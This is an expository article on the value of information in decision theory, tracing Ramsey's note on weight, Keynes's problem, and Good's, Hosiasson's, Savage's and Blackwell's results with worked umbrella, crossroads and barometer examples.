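# Ramsey's question about the value of information and its modern formulations

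## The question and the concepts needed to state it

In decision theory, the value of information is how much better an agent can expect to do if she learns something before she acts. A doctor can order a test before she prescribes, and a firm can commission a survey before it launches a product. Both could decide without this information, and getting it takes time and money. The question is how much someone should give up to find something out before acting.

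Frank Ramsey (1903–1930), a Cambridge philosopher, mathematician and economist, wrote a two-page note on the value of information that stayed among his papers for sixty years. In the note, *Weight or the Value of Knowledge* (Ramsey, 1990), he considers a proposition K that an agent could investigate and asks, "How much is it worthwhile to find out K?" He proves that finding out never lowers the agent's expected payoff if it costs nothing. Economists have since asked the same question about an agent who learns something before she deals with other people, whose behaviour may depend on what she knows.

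### Keynes's problem of weight

The word "weight" in Ramsey's title comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes's *Treatise on Probability* (1921). Keynes took a probability to be a logical relation between a hypothesis and a body of evidence. The balance of favourable and unfavourable evidence determines how probable the hypothesis is, and the total amount of relevant evidence determines what he called the weight of the argument. New relevant evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.

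Keynes illustrated the difference with two urns. We know that the first holds equal numbers of black and white balls. We do not know the proportion in the second, and we have no reason to expect one colour more than the other. The probability of drawing a white ball is one half in both cases, yet we know a good deal more about the first urn. If two probabilities are equal, should someone who has to act prefer the one that rests on more knowledge? Keynes called this question "highly perplexing" in a passage that Torsell (2024) quotes in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*. The completeness of the evidence seemed to him relevant to practical decisions, but he could not say how.

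His own view of probability made the question harder. Janina Hosiasson, a Polish logician who visited Cambridge in 1929–30, illustrated this with an example. A card drawn from a full pack lies face down on a table, so the probability that it is a court card (a jack, queen or king) is 3/13. We then find a mark on its back, and we know that only one in five of the marked cards is a court card. The probability becomes 1/5. On the logical view, probability is a relation between a hypothesis and evidence, so 3/13 is correct for the smaller body of evidence, just as 1/5 is correct for the larger. Anyone betting on the card would still rather use 1/5, and the logical view gives no obvious reason why. Torsell finds the difficulty already in a 1914 book by the Cambridge philosopher C. D. Broad, and the philosopher A. J. Ayer was still pressing it in 1957.

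Keynes considered Jacob Bernoulli's maxim that we should take into account all the information we have, and John Locke's that we should get all the information we can. He doubted that the two together were enough. Anyone who followed Locke's advice literally would never stop inquiring. At some point more evidence is no longer worth the trouble, and Keynes saw no evident principle for locating that point. The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce had tried to supply one in a note on the economy of research (1876), where he weighed the usefulness of reducing the error in a result against the cost of doing so.

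Zappia (2026) recounts in *Ramsey and Expected Utility Theory* that Keynes used weight as a reason to doubt that people should always choose the act with the highest expected value, since the information behind the probabilities might be very incomplete. Keynes did not propose another rule, but he returned to the idea in *The General Theory*, his main work in economics, where a footnote separates "very uncertain" from "very improbable" and refers back to his earlier chapter on weight. *Keynesian Uncertainty and the Weight of Arguments* (1990) starts from that footnote.

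Ramsey did not accept the logical relations. He wrote that he could not perceive them, and he suspected that other people could not either, because they agreed so little about what the relations were. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Frank Ramsey* (2019) describes his alternative, in which a probability is a person's degree of belief, measured by the extent to which she is prepared to act on it. This changes the problem of weight, because if probabilities guide action, one can ask what additional evidence does for the actions that follow from it and, in principle, answer with a number.

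### A decision without new information

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives a simple example. A woman about to go for a long walk must decide whether to carry an umbrella. A *payoff* is a number for how good she considers an outcome. The *state* is the fact she is unsure of and on which her payoff depends, here whether it will rain. Her *prior* is the probabilities she assigns to the states before she learns anything more, here 0.6 for rain and 0.4 for no rain.

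| | Rain (0.6) | No rain (0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 |

If she takes the umbrella, she stays dry but has to carry it whatever the weather, and if she leaves it, she gets soaked in the rain or stays dry with her hands free. The *expected payoff* of an act is the average of its payoffs, weighted by the probabilities of the states. Taking the umbrella has an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5, and leaving it has 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so she should take it.

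Payoffs have to measure how much better one outcome is than another, because a ranking of the outcomes would not settle whether she should take the umbrella. Suppose the payoffs were 4 for being dry and burdened, 2 for being wet and 8 for being dry and free. The order is the same as before, but taking the umbrella now has an expected payoff of 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so she should leave it. Only the zero point and the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature. Ramsey's essay *Truth and Probability*, written in 1926, contains a method for deriving both the payoffs and the probabilities from a person's choices among gambles. According to Zappia, economists eventually became interested in Ramsey because his method measured both.

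One assumption is easy to overlook: the probability of rain is 0.6 whichever act she chooses. Carrying an umbrella does not change the weather.

### Learning before acting

Suppose now that the walker can check a forecast before she leaves. The forecast is "rain" with probability 3/4 on days when it will rain and 1/8 on days when it will stay dry. These two numbers are all she needs to know about the forecaster. In this theory, an *experiment* is any source of information, such as a laboratory test or a rumour, described by the probability of each possible signal in each state.

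After each signal she revises her prior by Bayes' rule, and the result is her *posterior*. The probability that it rains and the forecast is "rain" is 0.6 × 3/4 = 0.45. The probability that it stays dry and the forecast is "rain" is 0.4 × 1/8 = 0.05. So she hears "rain" with probability 0.50, and her probability of rain then rises to 0.45/0.50 = 0.9. She hears "dry" with the remaining probability of 0.50. The probability that it rains and the forecast is "dry" is 0.6 × 1/4 = 0.15, so her posterior probability of rain after hearing "dry" is 0.15/0.50 = 0.3.

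The two posteriors average back to the prior: 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6. This is no accident of the numbers. Write μ(θ) for the prior probability of a state θ, and π(s|θ) for the probability of signal s in that state. The overall probability of the signal, P(s), is the sum of μ(θ)π(s|θ) over all states, and the posterior is

μ(θ|s) = μ(θ)π(s|θ) / P(s).

The average of the posteriors, weighted by the probabilities of their signals, equals the prior. Multiplying each posterior by the probability of its signal cancels P(s) and leaves μ(θ)π(s|θ). Summing over all signals then gives μ(θ), because some signal must occur and the π(s|θ) therefore add up to 1. Whitmeyer (2020), in *In Simple Communication Games, When Does Ex Ante Fact-Finding Benefit the Receiver?*, describes an experiment as a distribution of posteriors whose average is the prior. An agent can be sure that a forecast will change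 her probability of rain without knowing in which direction. If she expected the forecast to raise that probability on average, she should have raised it already.

### The value function and its shape

The *value function* V gives the highest expected payoff she can get by acting on a given belief (Ramsey wrote it φ). Let p be her probability of rain. Taking the umbrella gives her 5 at every p, and leaving it gives her 10(1 − p), so

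V(p) = the larger of 5 and 10 − 10p.

The graph has p on the horizontal axis and expected payoff on the vertical. The line for taking the umbrella is level at 5. The line for leaving it falls from 10 at p = 0, where she is certain of a dry day, to 0 at p = 1. Both lines are straight because the expected payoff of a fixed act changes in proportion to p. They cross at p = 0.5. At every belief she picks the act whose line is higher, so V follows the sloping line down to the crossing and then follows the level one. V bends at the crossing because the act she picks changes there. With more acts there would be more lines, and V would follow whichever was highest at each p.

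A function is *convex* if its graph never rises above the straight line joining two of its points. In symbols, for any two beliefs q and r and any weight t between 0 and 1,

V(tq + (1 − t)r) ≤ tV(q) + (1 − t)V(r).

The walker's graph has a height of 7 at p = 0.3 and 5 at p = 0.9. Halfway between these points, at p = 0.6, the line joining them has a height of 6, but the graph has a height of only 5.

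The forecast leaves her believing that the probability of rain is either 0.9 or 0.3. If she hears "rain", she takes the umbrella and expects a payoff of 5. If she hears "dry", she leaves it and expects 7. The two forecasts are equally likely, so checking gives her an expected payoff of 6, compared with 5 if she sets out without checking. The *value of information* is the expected payoff when she acts after the experiment minus the expected payoff when she acts without it, which here is 1. If the cost of checking is subtracted from her payoff, she should accept any cost below 1. A perfect forecast would leave her certain of rain with probability 0.6 and certain of a dry day with probability 0.4, for an expected payoff of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7. Its value is 2, the most that any forecast could be worth to her. A forecaster who predicts rain equally often on rainy and dry days leaves her belief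 at 0.6, so his forecast is worth nothing.

All of this is true only on average. With probability 0.15, the forecast is "dry" and it rains. She then gets 0 because she left her umbrella at home, whereas without the forecast she would have carried it and got 5. Such a case does not count against Ramsey's claim about free knowledge, which concerns her expectation before she looks at the forecast.

The example also helps to explain why Keynes was perplexed about the advantage of better evidence. V depends only on p. A walker who puts rain at 0.6 after a glance at the sky and another who puts it at 0.6 after studying decades of records have the same expected payoff today, 5. Once the evidence is in, its weight makes no difference to that figure. The advantage arises before the walker has seen the evidence, when the probability might still end up at 0.3 or 0.9. Nils-Eric Sahlin, who wrote the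 preamble to Ramsey's note, describes collecting evidence as a gamble with one's own expectation.

### What a game adds

Seeing a forecast does not change whether it rains, but other people may behave differently if they think the walker has seen one. Suppose she passes a stall whose owner sets the price of his umbrellas after noticing whether she has checked her phone. Her payoff now depends on what he believes she knows, and his best price depends on how he expects her to respond to it. This is a game, meaning that several players act and each player's payoff depends on what the others do. A player's strategy is a plan that fixes what she will do after each thing she might learn, and an equilibrium is a set of strategies in which each player does the best she can given the others' strategies. A full description of the game must also include who knows what, and what each player believes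 about the others' knowledge. The function V took everything outside the agent as given, but in a game, learning can change how the others play. Whitmeyer studies Ramsey's question in a game where an informed sender chooses a message and a receiver sees it and then acts, and asks whether free information beforehand benefits the receiver in expectation. It matters greatly whether the others can see that a player has learned something, because Abraham Neyman showed in 1991 that information cannot harm a player if the others are unaware that she has it.

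## Ramsey's two answers

Ramsey discussed the value of information in two places. On one page of *Truth and Probability*, a traveller decides how far she would walk to ask for directions, and Ramsey infers from that distance how strongly she believes she is on the right road. In the note on weight, he starts from the strength of the belief and works out what further knowledge is worth.

### Asking the way

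In *Truth and Probability*, Ramsey (1926) wanted to measure how strongly a person believes something. He argued for measuring how far she would act on the belief rather than how strongly she feels it, because people feel hardly anything about the beliefs they take most for granted. The traditional method was to offer her bets and find the lowest odds she would accept. Ramsey thought this sound in principle but inexact, because an extra pound means less to someone who already has many, some people enjoy betting and others dislike it, and the offer of a bet may change her opinion.

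He therefore began from the general theory that people act in the way they think most likely to get them what they want. If a person is unsure whether a proposition is true, she multiplies the value of any good or bad outcome that depends on it by a fraction, which Ramsey defined as her degree of belief. He knew that psychologists had abandoned this theory, but he compared it to Newtonian mechanics, which is still useful even though physicists know it is false.

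His example is a traveller at a crossroads who thinks, but isn't certain, that one of the two roads is the right one. She sets off along it, looking out for someone to ask, and sees a person half a mile away across the fields. Whether she goes over to ask depends on how unpleasant the fields are, how bad it would be to continue on the wrong road, and how confident she is in her choice. The more confident she is, the less far she will go to check.

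Let r be the value to her of arriving at the right place, w the value of arriving at the wrong one, and p her degree of belief that she is on the right road. Going x yards to ask costs her f(x). Ramsey imagines that she faces the same choice n times and is on the right road in np of them. (Elsewhere he adds that she may have to forget the earlier occasions, since otherwise she would soon know the way.) If she never asks, her total is

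npr + n(1 − p)w.

If she asks every time, she always arrives at the right place but always pays for the detour, so her total is

nr − nf(x).

Subtracting the first total from the second and dividing by n leaves (r − w)(1 − p) − f(x), and asking pays as long as this is positive. At the greatest distance she would be willing to go, d, she is indifferent between asking and carrying on. This gives

f(d) = (r − w)(1 − p).

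The right-hand side is the loss from a mistake multiplied by the probability that she is making one.

Suppose that r = 100, w = 40 and p = 0.8. If she carries on without asking, she expects 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. If she could learn the way without a detour, she would be sure of 100. So she should give up at most 12 to ask, which matches the formula, 60 × 0.2 = 12. If every 50 yards of field takes 1 off her total, she will go up to 600 yards. The person half a mile (880 yards) away is then too far, and would be worth asking only if her confidence were no higher than about 0.7.

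Ramsey had no interest here in advising travellers. He wanted to find p, so he rearranged the formula:

p = 1 − f(d)/(r − w).

An observer who knows how much the traveller values each destination, and how much she dislikes crossing fields, can calculate her degree of belief from how far she would go. If she would go at most 300 yards, and a walk of that length has a disutility of 6 for her, her degree of belief is 1 − 6/60 = 0.9.

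The formula holds only for the road she thinks more likely, because someone who gives a road a probability of 0.2 takes the other one. The price is therefore highest, at 30 in the example, when p is one half, and falls to zero as she becomes certain of either road. To measure a belief below one half, the observer has to apply the formula to the other road and subtract the result from 1.

The observer must also be able to put numbers on the goods beforehand. Ramsey dropped this assumption a page later and constructed the numbers from choices among gambles. Suppose a person is indifferent between getting α for certain and a gamble that gives her β if a proposition is true and γ if it is false. Ramsey defined her degree of belief in the proposition as (α − γ)/(β − γ). The crossroads example has this form. At the critical distance, the traveller is indifferent between asking, which gives her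 100 − 12 = 88 for certain, and carrying on, which gives her 100 if she is right and 40 if she is wrong. Her degree of belief that she is right is therefore (88 − 40)/(100 − 40) = 0.8.

In *Ramsey's Farmer*, Wagenmakers retells the story using only walking distances. Harriet stands at a T-junction, a distance D from her hotel. If she turns the wrong way, she walks D to another village and then 2D back to the hotel, which is 2D further than necessary. A farmer who knows the way is a distance F from the junction, so asking him adds 2F to her walk. If her guess is right with probability p, guessing adds 2D(1 − p) on average, and she is indifferent when F = D(1 − p). If the hotel is 3 kilometres away and she is 80% sure of the turning, she should go up to 600 metres to find the farmer. The numbers differ from Ramsey's because Harriet always reaches her hotel, and a mistake only lengthens her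 walk. Wagenmakers concludes that uncertainty can be expressed as the fair price of information that would remove it. In both versions the informant is never wrong, and a less reliable one would be worth less.

### An undated manuscript

Neither text was in print when Ramsey died in January 1930, aged 26. *Truth and Probability* came out in 1931 in a volume edited by his friend Richard Braithwaite. Keynes found the volume's work on probability "fragmentary and not completely satisfactory", and economists paid the essay little attention until the early 1950s, as Zappia recounts. The statistician Leonard Savage praised it in 1954, in a book that also contains his own proof that free observations are worth making. He could not have known that Ramsey had proved something similar, because the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* did not print the note until 1990.

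The American philosopher Brian Skyrms had come across the two manuscript pages some years earlier. Torsell dates the find to 1986 and places it in the Ramsey archives "at Cambridge", citing Skyrms's own account, *Discovering "Weight, or the value of knowledge"* (2006). But the manuscript was in Pittsburgh by then. The *Guide to the Frank Plumpton Ramsey Papers, 1920-1930* records that the University of Pittsburgh bought the collection in 1983 from Bernard Quaritch, a London dealer, and processed it in 1984. Sahlin's preamble to Ramsey's note gives the Pittsburgh document numbers, and Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, thanks the Pittsburgh archive for permission to reproduce a diagram from it. Cambridge University Library received its own small group of Ramsey manuscripts only in January 2008, according to *Frank Plumpton Ramsey*, an entry in the British catalogue Archives Hub. Unless Skyrms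 saw a copy in Cambridge, he must have found the note in Pittsburgh.

The note is harder to date. Few of the Pittsburgh papers are dated, and the University of Pittsburgh places them all between 1920, when Ramsey arrived at Cambridge, and his death. He took the note's notation and the word "weight" from Keynes's *Treatise*, which suggests that he wrote it in 1921 or later. He could have written it before or after his 1926 essay.

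Ramsey follows Keynes in writing a/h for the probability of a proposition a given h, where h is what the agent already knows. He also reuses letters from the essay with new meanings. In the essay, r is the value of arriving at the right place, and f is the disadvantage of walking. In the note, r is the probability of a once the agent has learned that K is true, while f₁ and f₂ are her payoffs when a is true and when it is false.

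### Why the curve bends upwards

Let a be the proposition that it will rain tomorrow, and let p now be the agent's probability for a. Ramsey begins with the lemma that the value function φ has a positive second derivative, φ″(p) > 0, so its graph curves upwards everywhere.

The agent in the note does not pick from a short list of acts. She sets one or more variables, x₁, x₂ and so on, each of which can take any value in some range. A caterer who has to decide how much food to order for an outdoor party controls one such variable. Call it x. Her payoff is f₁(x) if it rains and f₂(x) if it does not, and she chooses x to make

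p f₁(x) + (1 − p) f₂(x)

as large as possible. At the top of a smooth hill the ground is level, and it curves downwards on either side. The best x therefore satisfies two conditions:

p f₁′(x) + (1 − p) f₂′(x) = 0, and

D = p f₁″(x) + (1 − p) f₂″(x) < 0.

The best order depends on how likely rain is, so write it x(p). Putting x(p) into the expected payoff gives φ(p), and differentiating with respect to p gives

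φ′(p) = f₁ − f₂ + [p f₁′ + (1 − p) f₂′] x′(p),

where the payoffs and their derivatives are those at x(p). The expression in square brackets is zero by the first condition. A tiny change in the order makes no difference at the top of the hill, which leaves φ′(p) = f₁ − f₂. Differentiating once more gives

φ″(p) = (f₁′ − f₂′) x′(p).

To find its sign, Ramsey goes back to the first condition. It holds at every p, so it can itself be differentiated with respect to p:

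f₁′ − f₂′ + D x′(p) = 0.

Hence f₁′ − f₂′ equals −D x′(p), and

φ″(p) = −D [x′(p)]².

Since D is negative and the square is positive whenever the best order changes with the probability of rain, φ″(p) is positive in that case. The argument is the same with several variables, except that a matrix of second derivatives replaces D.

This can also be shown without calculus. If the caterer left her order fixed while p changed, her expected payoff would move along a straight line. By adjusting the order as p changes, she does better than that, except at the p for which the fixed order was best. The curve φ therefore touches the line at that p and rises above it on both sides.

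Skyrms spells out the assumptions behind the lemma. The expected payoff must be a twice-differentiable function of the variable, and its maximum must not lie at either end of the variable's range. The best choice must also differ depending on whether a is certainly true or certainly false. If the caterer ordered the same amount for a wet day as for a dry one, she would order that amount at every p, and φ would be a straight line.

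### The gain from finding out K

The agent can now find out whether another proposition, K, is true. K might be that the barometer is falling. Let k be its probability, r the probability of rain if the barometer is falling, and s the probability of rain if it is not. Her present probability of rain is the average of the two:

p = kr + (1 − k)s.

If she acts without looking at the barometer, she expects φ(p). If she looks first, she will expect φ(r) with probability k and φ(s) with probability 1 − k. The difference is the value of finding out K:

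gain = kφ(r) + (1 − k)φ(s) − φ(p).

Ramsey drew a diagram to show that the gain is positive. A straight line joins the points on the curve above r and s. Above p, the line has height kφ(r) + (1 − k)φ(s) and the curve has height φ(p). The gain is the length of the vertical segment PQ between them. The curve bends upwards everywhere, so the line lies above it between r and s, and PQ has a positive length. The only exception Ramsey lists is p = r = s, when the barometer has no bearing on the rain. He evidently takes K to be uncertain as well, since there would be nothing to find out if k were 0 or 1.

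Numbers are easiest to follow with a simple payoff. Suppose a weather forecaster has to announce a number x between 0 and 1. The truth counts as 1 if it rains and 0 if it does not, and she loses the square of the distance between her number and the truth. Her payoffs are f₁(x) = −(1 − x)² and f₂(x) = −x², and she maximises

−p(1 − x)² − (1 − p)x².

The derivative is 2p(1 − x) − 2(1 − p)x, which simplifies to 2(p − x). It is zero at x = p, so her best announcement is her own probability. Putting x = p back into the expected payoff gives

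φ(p) = −p(1 − p)² − (1 − p)p² = −p(1 − p).

Her expected loss is zero when she is certain and largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. The second derivative of φ is 2 everywhere, as the lemma requires.

Since φ(p) = p² − p, the gain from learning K is k(r² − r) + (1 − k)(s² − s) − (p² − p). The terms without squares cancel, because kr + (1 − k)s equals p. What remains is kr² + (1 − k)s² − p², and substituting for p and collecting terms gives

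gain = k(1 − k)(r − s)².

If k = 0.5, r = 0.8 and s = 0.4, then p = 0.6. Before looking, she expects −0.6 × 0.4 = −0.24. If the barometer is falling, she will expect −0.8 × 0.2 = −0.16, and if not, −0.4 × 0.6 = −0.24. The average is −0.20, so looking is worth 0.04. Learning for certain whether it will rain would remove the whole expected loss and so be worth 0.24, six times as much.

If the barometer is not falling, the forecaster's probability moves from 0.6 to 0.4. She is just as unsure as before, but looking has still helped her. If she kept announcing 0.6, her expected loss would be 0.4 × 0.4² + 0.6 × 0.6² = 0.28 instead of 0.24. If the barometer is falling, her probability moves to 0.8, and announcing 0.6 would give an expected loss of 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² = 0.20 instead of 0.16. Looking therefore reduces her expected loss by 0.04 in either case.

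The gain depends on the square of the distance between r and s, so it shrinks quickly as the evidence gets weaker. The forecaster's prior is 0.6 in every row below.

| What she can learn | Probability of rain afterwards | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it will rain | 1 or 0 | 0.24 |
| The barometer above | 0.8 or 0.4 | 0.04 |
| A poorer barometer | 0.7 or 0.5 | 0.01 |
| A very poor barometer | 0.61 or 0.59 | 0.0001 |

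In the last three rows the two outcomes are equally likely. The very poor barometer still has some value, as Ramsey's proof requires, but so little that hardly any real forecaster would bother to read it.

### Evidence that falls short of the truth

Ramsey goes beyond the case in which the agent learns whether a itself is true and considers a different proposition, K. Skyrms points out that the first case would have been enough for a theorem about free knowledge, and he finds it much more interesting that Ramsey went further. Most real evidence is like K, since a barometer or a medical test changes the probability of what we care about without settling it. The proof requires, however, that K matter to the agent only through its effect on the probability of a. If a falling barometer also meant that the caterer's guests would have headaches and eat less, then f₁ and f₂ would themselves depend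 on K, and φ(r) would no longer give her expected payoff after learning K.

Skyrms connects this with probability kinematics, which the philosopher Richard Jeffrey developed in the 1960s. Jeffrey wanted a rule for experiences that make a proposition more probable without making anything certain, such as a glimpse of a cloth by candlelight. Suppose that three hypotheses about the cloth's colour have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the glimpse raises the first to 0.6 but gives no other information. The other two then share the remaining 0.4 in their old ratio of three to two, which gives 0.24 and 0.16. The mathematician W. F. Donkin had stated part of this rule in 1851. On a page of notes on Donkin's article, now in Pittsburgh, Ramsey copied out the passage about the unchanged ratios. He also put a sentence from Donkin at the head of his 1926 essay.

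The evidence shows that Ramsey knew the idea, though the note on weight does not need it. The agent in the note learns whether K is true, and r and s are ordinary conditional probabilities. Skyrms treats Ramsey's case only as a special instance of the later theory, with two possible results.

Ramsey returns to Keynes's question about weight at the end of the note, where he writes "Increase in weight" after his expression for the gain. Sahlin thinks Ramsey showed how large the increase is. If the gain measures this increase, Ramsey's notion of weight differs from Keynes's. The barometer would add weight for the caterer but none for someone who plans to spend the day in a library, although both have learned the same thing. For Keynes, it would have added weight to the argument for rain in both cases.

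### Where the two answers meet

The note's expression for the gain also applies to the crossroads. When the traveller asks the way, she learns which road is right, so her probability for the road she is on becomes 1 or 0. She then gets 100 in either case, because she can change roads. The gain from asking is therefore 100 − 88 = 12, the same figure as before.

The note makes a claim that could be false of a particular traveller. An observer can measure p, k, r and s by other means, such as small bets, and then calculate what she ought to pay to learn K. If she offers more or less than that, her choices are inconsistent. The claim would be circular if the price she would pay defined her belief, because a traveller with a belief of 0.8 would then pay 12 by definition.

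The expression for the gain carries over, but the lemma does not. The traveller has only two roads to choose from, so she has no variable to adjust by small amounts. Her value function consists of two straight pieces that meet at p = 0.5, and φ″ is zero along each piece. Suppose inspecting some wheel ruts would change her belief from 0.8 to either 0.9 or 0.7, with equal probability. At 0.9 she expects 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and at 0.7 she expects 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 40 = 82. The average is 88, the same as she expects without looking. The ruts are relevant to which road is right, but she will stay on the same road whatever they show, so she should pay nothing to see them.

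## The general theorem that free information never hurts a lone decision maker

In 1967 the British statistician I. J. Good published a proof that if an agent can carry out an experiment at no cost before she chooses an act, her expected payoff from doing so is at least as high as from choosing at once. Unlike Ramsey's proof, Good's works for any list of acts, even one as short as the traveller's two roads.

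Good's three-page note replied to Ayer's 1957 conference paper, which raised the same difficulty for the logical view of probability as Hosiasson's marked card. Good thought the answer lay in the use of probabilities for making rational choices. Torsell quotes his remark that "seventeen distinguished philosophers of science", meaning Ayer and those who discussed Ayer's paper, had overlooked this connection.

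### The sum of the maxima

The walker's umbrella decision illustrates the proof. With probability 0.45 the forecast is "rain" and it rains, and with probability 0.05 the forecast is "rain" and it stays dry. Taking the umbrella in those cases contributes 0.45 × 5 + 0.05 × 5 = 2.5 to her expected payoff, while leaving it at home contributes 0.45 × 0 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. The same calculation for the forecast "dry", with probabilities 0.15 for rain and 0.35 for dry weather, completes the table.

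| | Forecast "rain" | Forecast "dry" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Leave it at home | 0.5 | 3.5 | 4 |

Without the forecast she has to choose one row and accept every entry in it, so she can get at most 5. With the forecast she can choose the larger entry in each column, which gives her 2.5 + 3.5 = 6.

In general, let u(a, θ) be the payoff of act a in state θ. The entry for act a and signal s is

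g(a, s) = Σ_θ μ(θ) π(s|θ) u(a, θ).

Dividing a column by the probability of its signal turns the entries into the expected payoffs she would calculate from her posterior, so the act with the largest entry is the one she will choose after that signal. The theorem is then the inequality

Σ_s max_a g(a, s) ≥ max_a Σ_s g(a, s).

It holds because no entry in the row with the highest total is larger than the largest entry in its column. That row's total therefore cannot exceed the sum of the columns' largest entries.

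Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy. A government that wants to maximise total net income can impose one tax regime on all fifty American states or give each state the regime that works best there. The second policy does at least as well in every state, so it does at least as well in the country as a whole.

The two sides of the inequality are equal exactly when a single row has the largest entry, or ties for it, in every column. Looking then gains her nothing, because one act is best whatever she sees. Suppose a forecast would move the walker's probability of rain from 0.6 to either 0.7 or 0.5, with equal probability. At 0.5 she expects 5 from either act, so she might leave the umbrella behind, but the forecast is still worth nothing. The gain is positive only if there is some chance of a signal that would make another act better than the one she would otherwise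 have chosen.

### True evidence that misleads

The theorem is not obvious, because learning something true can lead a person to a worse outcome. Pettigrew (2024) gives an example in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*. Someone thinks sun, wind and rain equally likely. Staying indoors is worth 8 to her in any weather, and going out is worth 14 in sun, 6 in wind and 1 in rain. Going out has an expected payoff of 7, so she stays in. If she learns that it is not raining, the expected payoff of going out rises to 10 and she goes. But if it is windy, she gets 6 instead of the 8 she would have had without the information.

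She learned something true and reasoned correctly from it. Still, finding out whether it is raining was a good idea. With probability 2/3 she learns that it is not raining and expects 10, and with probability 1/3 she learns that it is and gets 8 indoors. The average is about 9.3, so the information is worth 1.3 to her.

The pragmatist William James argued that true beliefs are useful, and G. E. Moore objected in 1908 that some of them are a hindrance. Loewer, in *The Truth Pays*, finds something right in each view. Learning part of the truth can lower the payoff an agent actually gets, as on the windy day, but learning the whole truth about the state never can, because she then chooses the best act for that state.

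### Evidence one already has

Good's theorem is about collecting new evidence, whereas the principle Ayer discussed, which the philosopher Rudolf Carnap had called the principle of total evidence, is about using all the evidence one already has. Good replied that an agent's existing evidence is like a written record, and that consulting a record is itself an observation. If consulting it takes almost no effort, she should do so before she acts.

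If the information is free, the same inequality therefore implies both Bernoulli's maxim and Locke's, which had troubled Keynes. Keynes's worry that Locke's advice has no stopping point still applies in an extreme case. Skyrms imagines an agent who can always make another free observation and can always put off her decision. If she made every observation, she would never act. The theorem does not justify this policy, because it compares choosing now with choosing after an experiment, and she never chooses.

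### A proof from convexity

The value function V gives a shorter proof. Suppose a is the best act at a belief between two others, q and r. The expected payoff of a fixed act is linear in the belief, so V at the belief in between is a weighted average of a's expected payoffs at q and r. Those payoffs can't exceed V(q) and V(r), the best available at each belief. V is therefore convex, however many acts the agent has.

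Her posteriors average back to her prior. For a convex function, the average of the values at several points is never below the value at the average point, a fact known as Jensen's inequality. Hence

Σ_s P(s) V(posterior after s) ≥ V(prior).

The left-hand side is her expected payoff if she looks first, and the right-hand side is her expected payoff if she does not. The two sides are equal if all the posteriors lie on one straight segment of V, as they did for the wheel ruts at the crossroads.

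### Hosiasson's bets and Savage's axioms

Hosiasson published an argument of this kind before Good did, in *Mind* in January 1931, shortly after her year in Cambridge. Braithwaite had shown her *Truth and Probability*, and she acknowledged its influence on her treatment of probabilities as guides to action.

Torsell illustrates her argument with a bag of coloured coins. Red coins land heads with probability 0.8 and blue ones with probability 0.3. 40% of the coins are red, so the average probability of heads over the bag is 0.5. Suppose someone bets on 100 tosses, each with a coin from the bag, and wins 10 for each correct call. She may as well call heads every time if she does not see the colours, but if she sees them, she calls heads for red coins and tails for blue.

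Hosiasson first assumed that the frequencies match the probabilities exactly. There are then 40 tosses of red coins, giving 32 heads, and 60 of blue coins, giving 42 tails. Calling heads throughout wins 50 times and earns 500. Calling heads on red and tails on blue wins 32 + 42 = 74 times and earns 740. On this assumption the better-informed bettor is certain to end up with at least as much, whereas Good's theorem is only about what she can expect.

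But Hosiasson did not think that probabilities have to equal frequencies, so she gave another version in which the bettor adds up the expected gains of her bets. The sums are the same, 40 × 8 + 60 × 7 = 740 against 100 × 5 = 500, but 740 is now an expectation. Hosiasson still assumed that each colour turns up as often as its probability implies, though Torsell can find no use for this assumption in the equations.

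Like Good, Hosiasson relied on the fact that a bettor who knows more can still make the bet she would have made in ignorance. She makes a different bet only if she expects more from it. Hosiasson's result covers only a sequence of similar bets, whereas Good's covers any decision. Pettigrew also credits Hosiasson with proving that more detailed information is worth at least as much as less detailed information about the same case.

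Savage proved the theorem in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and one of that book's axioms, the sure-thing principle, gives another way to see why it holds. The principle says that if someone would prefer one option to another on learning that something is true, and also on learning that it is false, she should prefer it before she learns which. Pettigrew applies this to the choice between looking and not looking. Whichever forecast the walker hears, she will consider the act she then chooses at least as good as the one she would have chosen without looking, so she will be glad to have looked, or at least not sorry. By the principle, she should therefore want to look beforehand.

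### When one source is better than another

An agent often has to choose between two sources of information, and the main result about this choice is due to the American statistician David Blackwell. Suppose the walker doesn't see the forecast but hears it from a friend, who reports the opposite one time in five, at random. On a rainy day the friend says "rain" with probability 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.65.

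| | Forecast says "rain" | Forecast says "dry" | Friend says "rain" | Friend says "dry" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rainy day | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.35 |
| Dry day | 0.125 | 0.875 | 0.275 | 0.725 |

After she listens to the friend, her probability of rain is equally likely to be 0.78 or 0.42. If she saw the forecast, it would be 0.9 or 0.3. She expects 5 at 0.78 and 5.8 at 0.42, an average of 5.4, so the friend's report is worth 0.4 to her, compared with 1 for the forecast.

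One experiment is *more informative* than another if adding noise to the first one's signals, as the friend does to the forecast, produces the second. The noise must not depend on the weather itself. A more informative experiment is at least as good for any decision. Someone who sees the forecast could use a random number to reverse it one time in five, then act as she would have on the friend's word. She would do exactly as well as if she had listened to him, and she is free to respond differently if that would be better.

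Blackwell's theorem adds the converse. If one experiment is at least as valuable as another in every decision problem, then the second can be produced by adding noise to the first. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, could prove this only when there are two states. The statisticians Sherman and Stein soon proved it for any experiments with finitely many outcomes. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, gave a new proof without that restriction.

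A third way to make the comparison is by posteriors. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* describes the more informative experiment as the one with more dispersed posteriors, meaning that they give a higher average for every convex function. The forecast's posteriors, 0.9 and 0.3, are further apart than the friend's and have the same average. Since every value function is convex, the wider spread can never hurt the decision maker.

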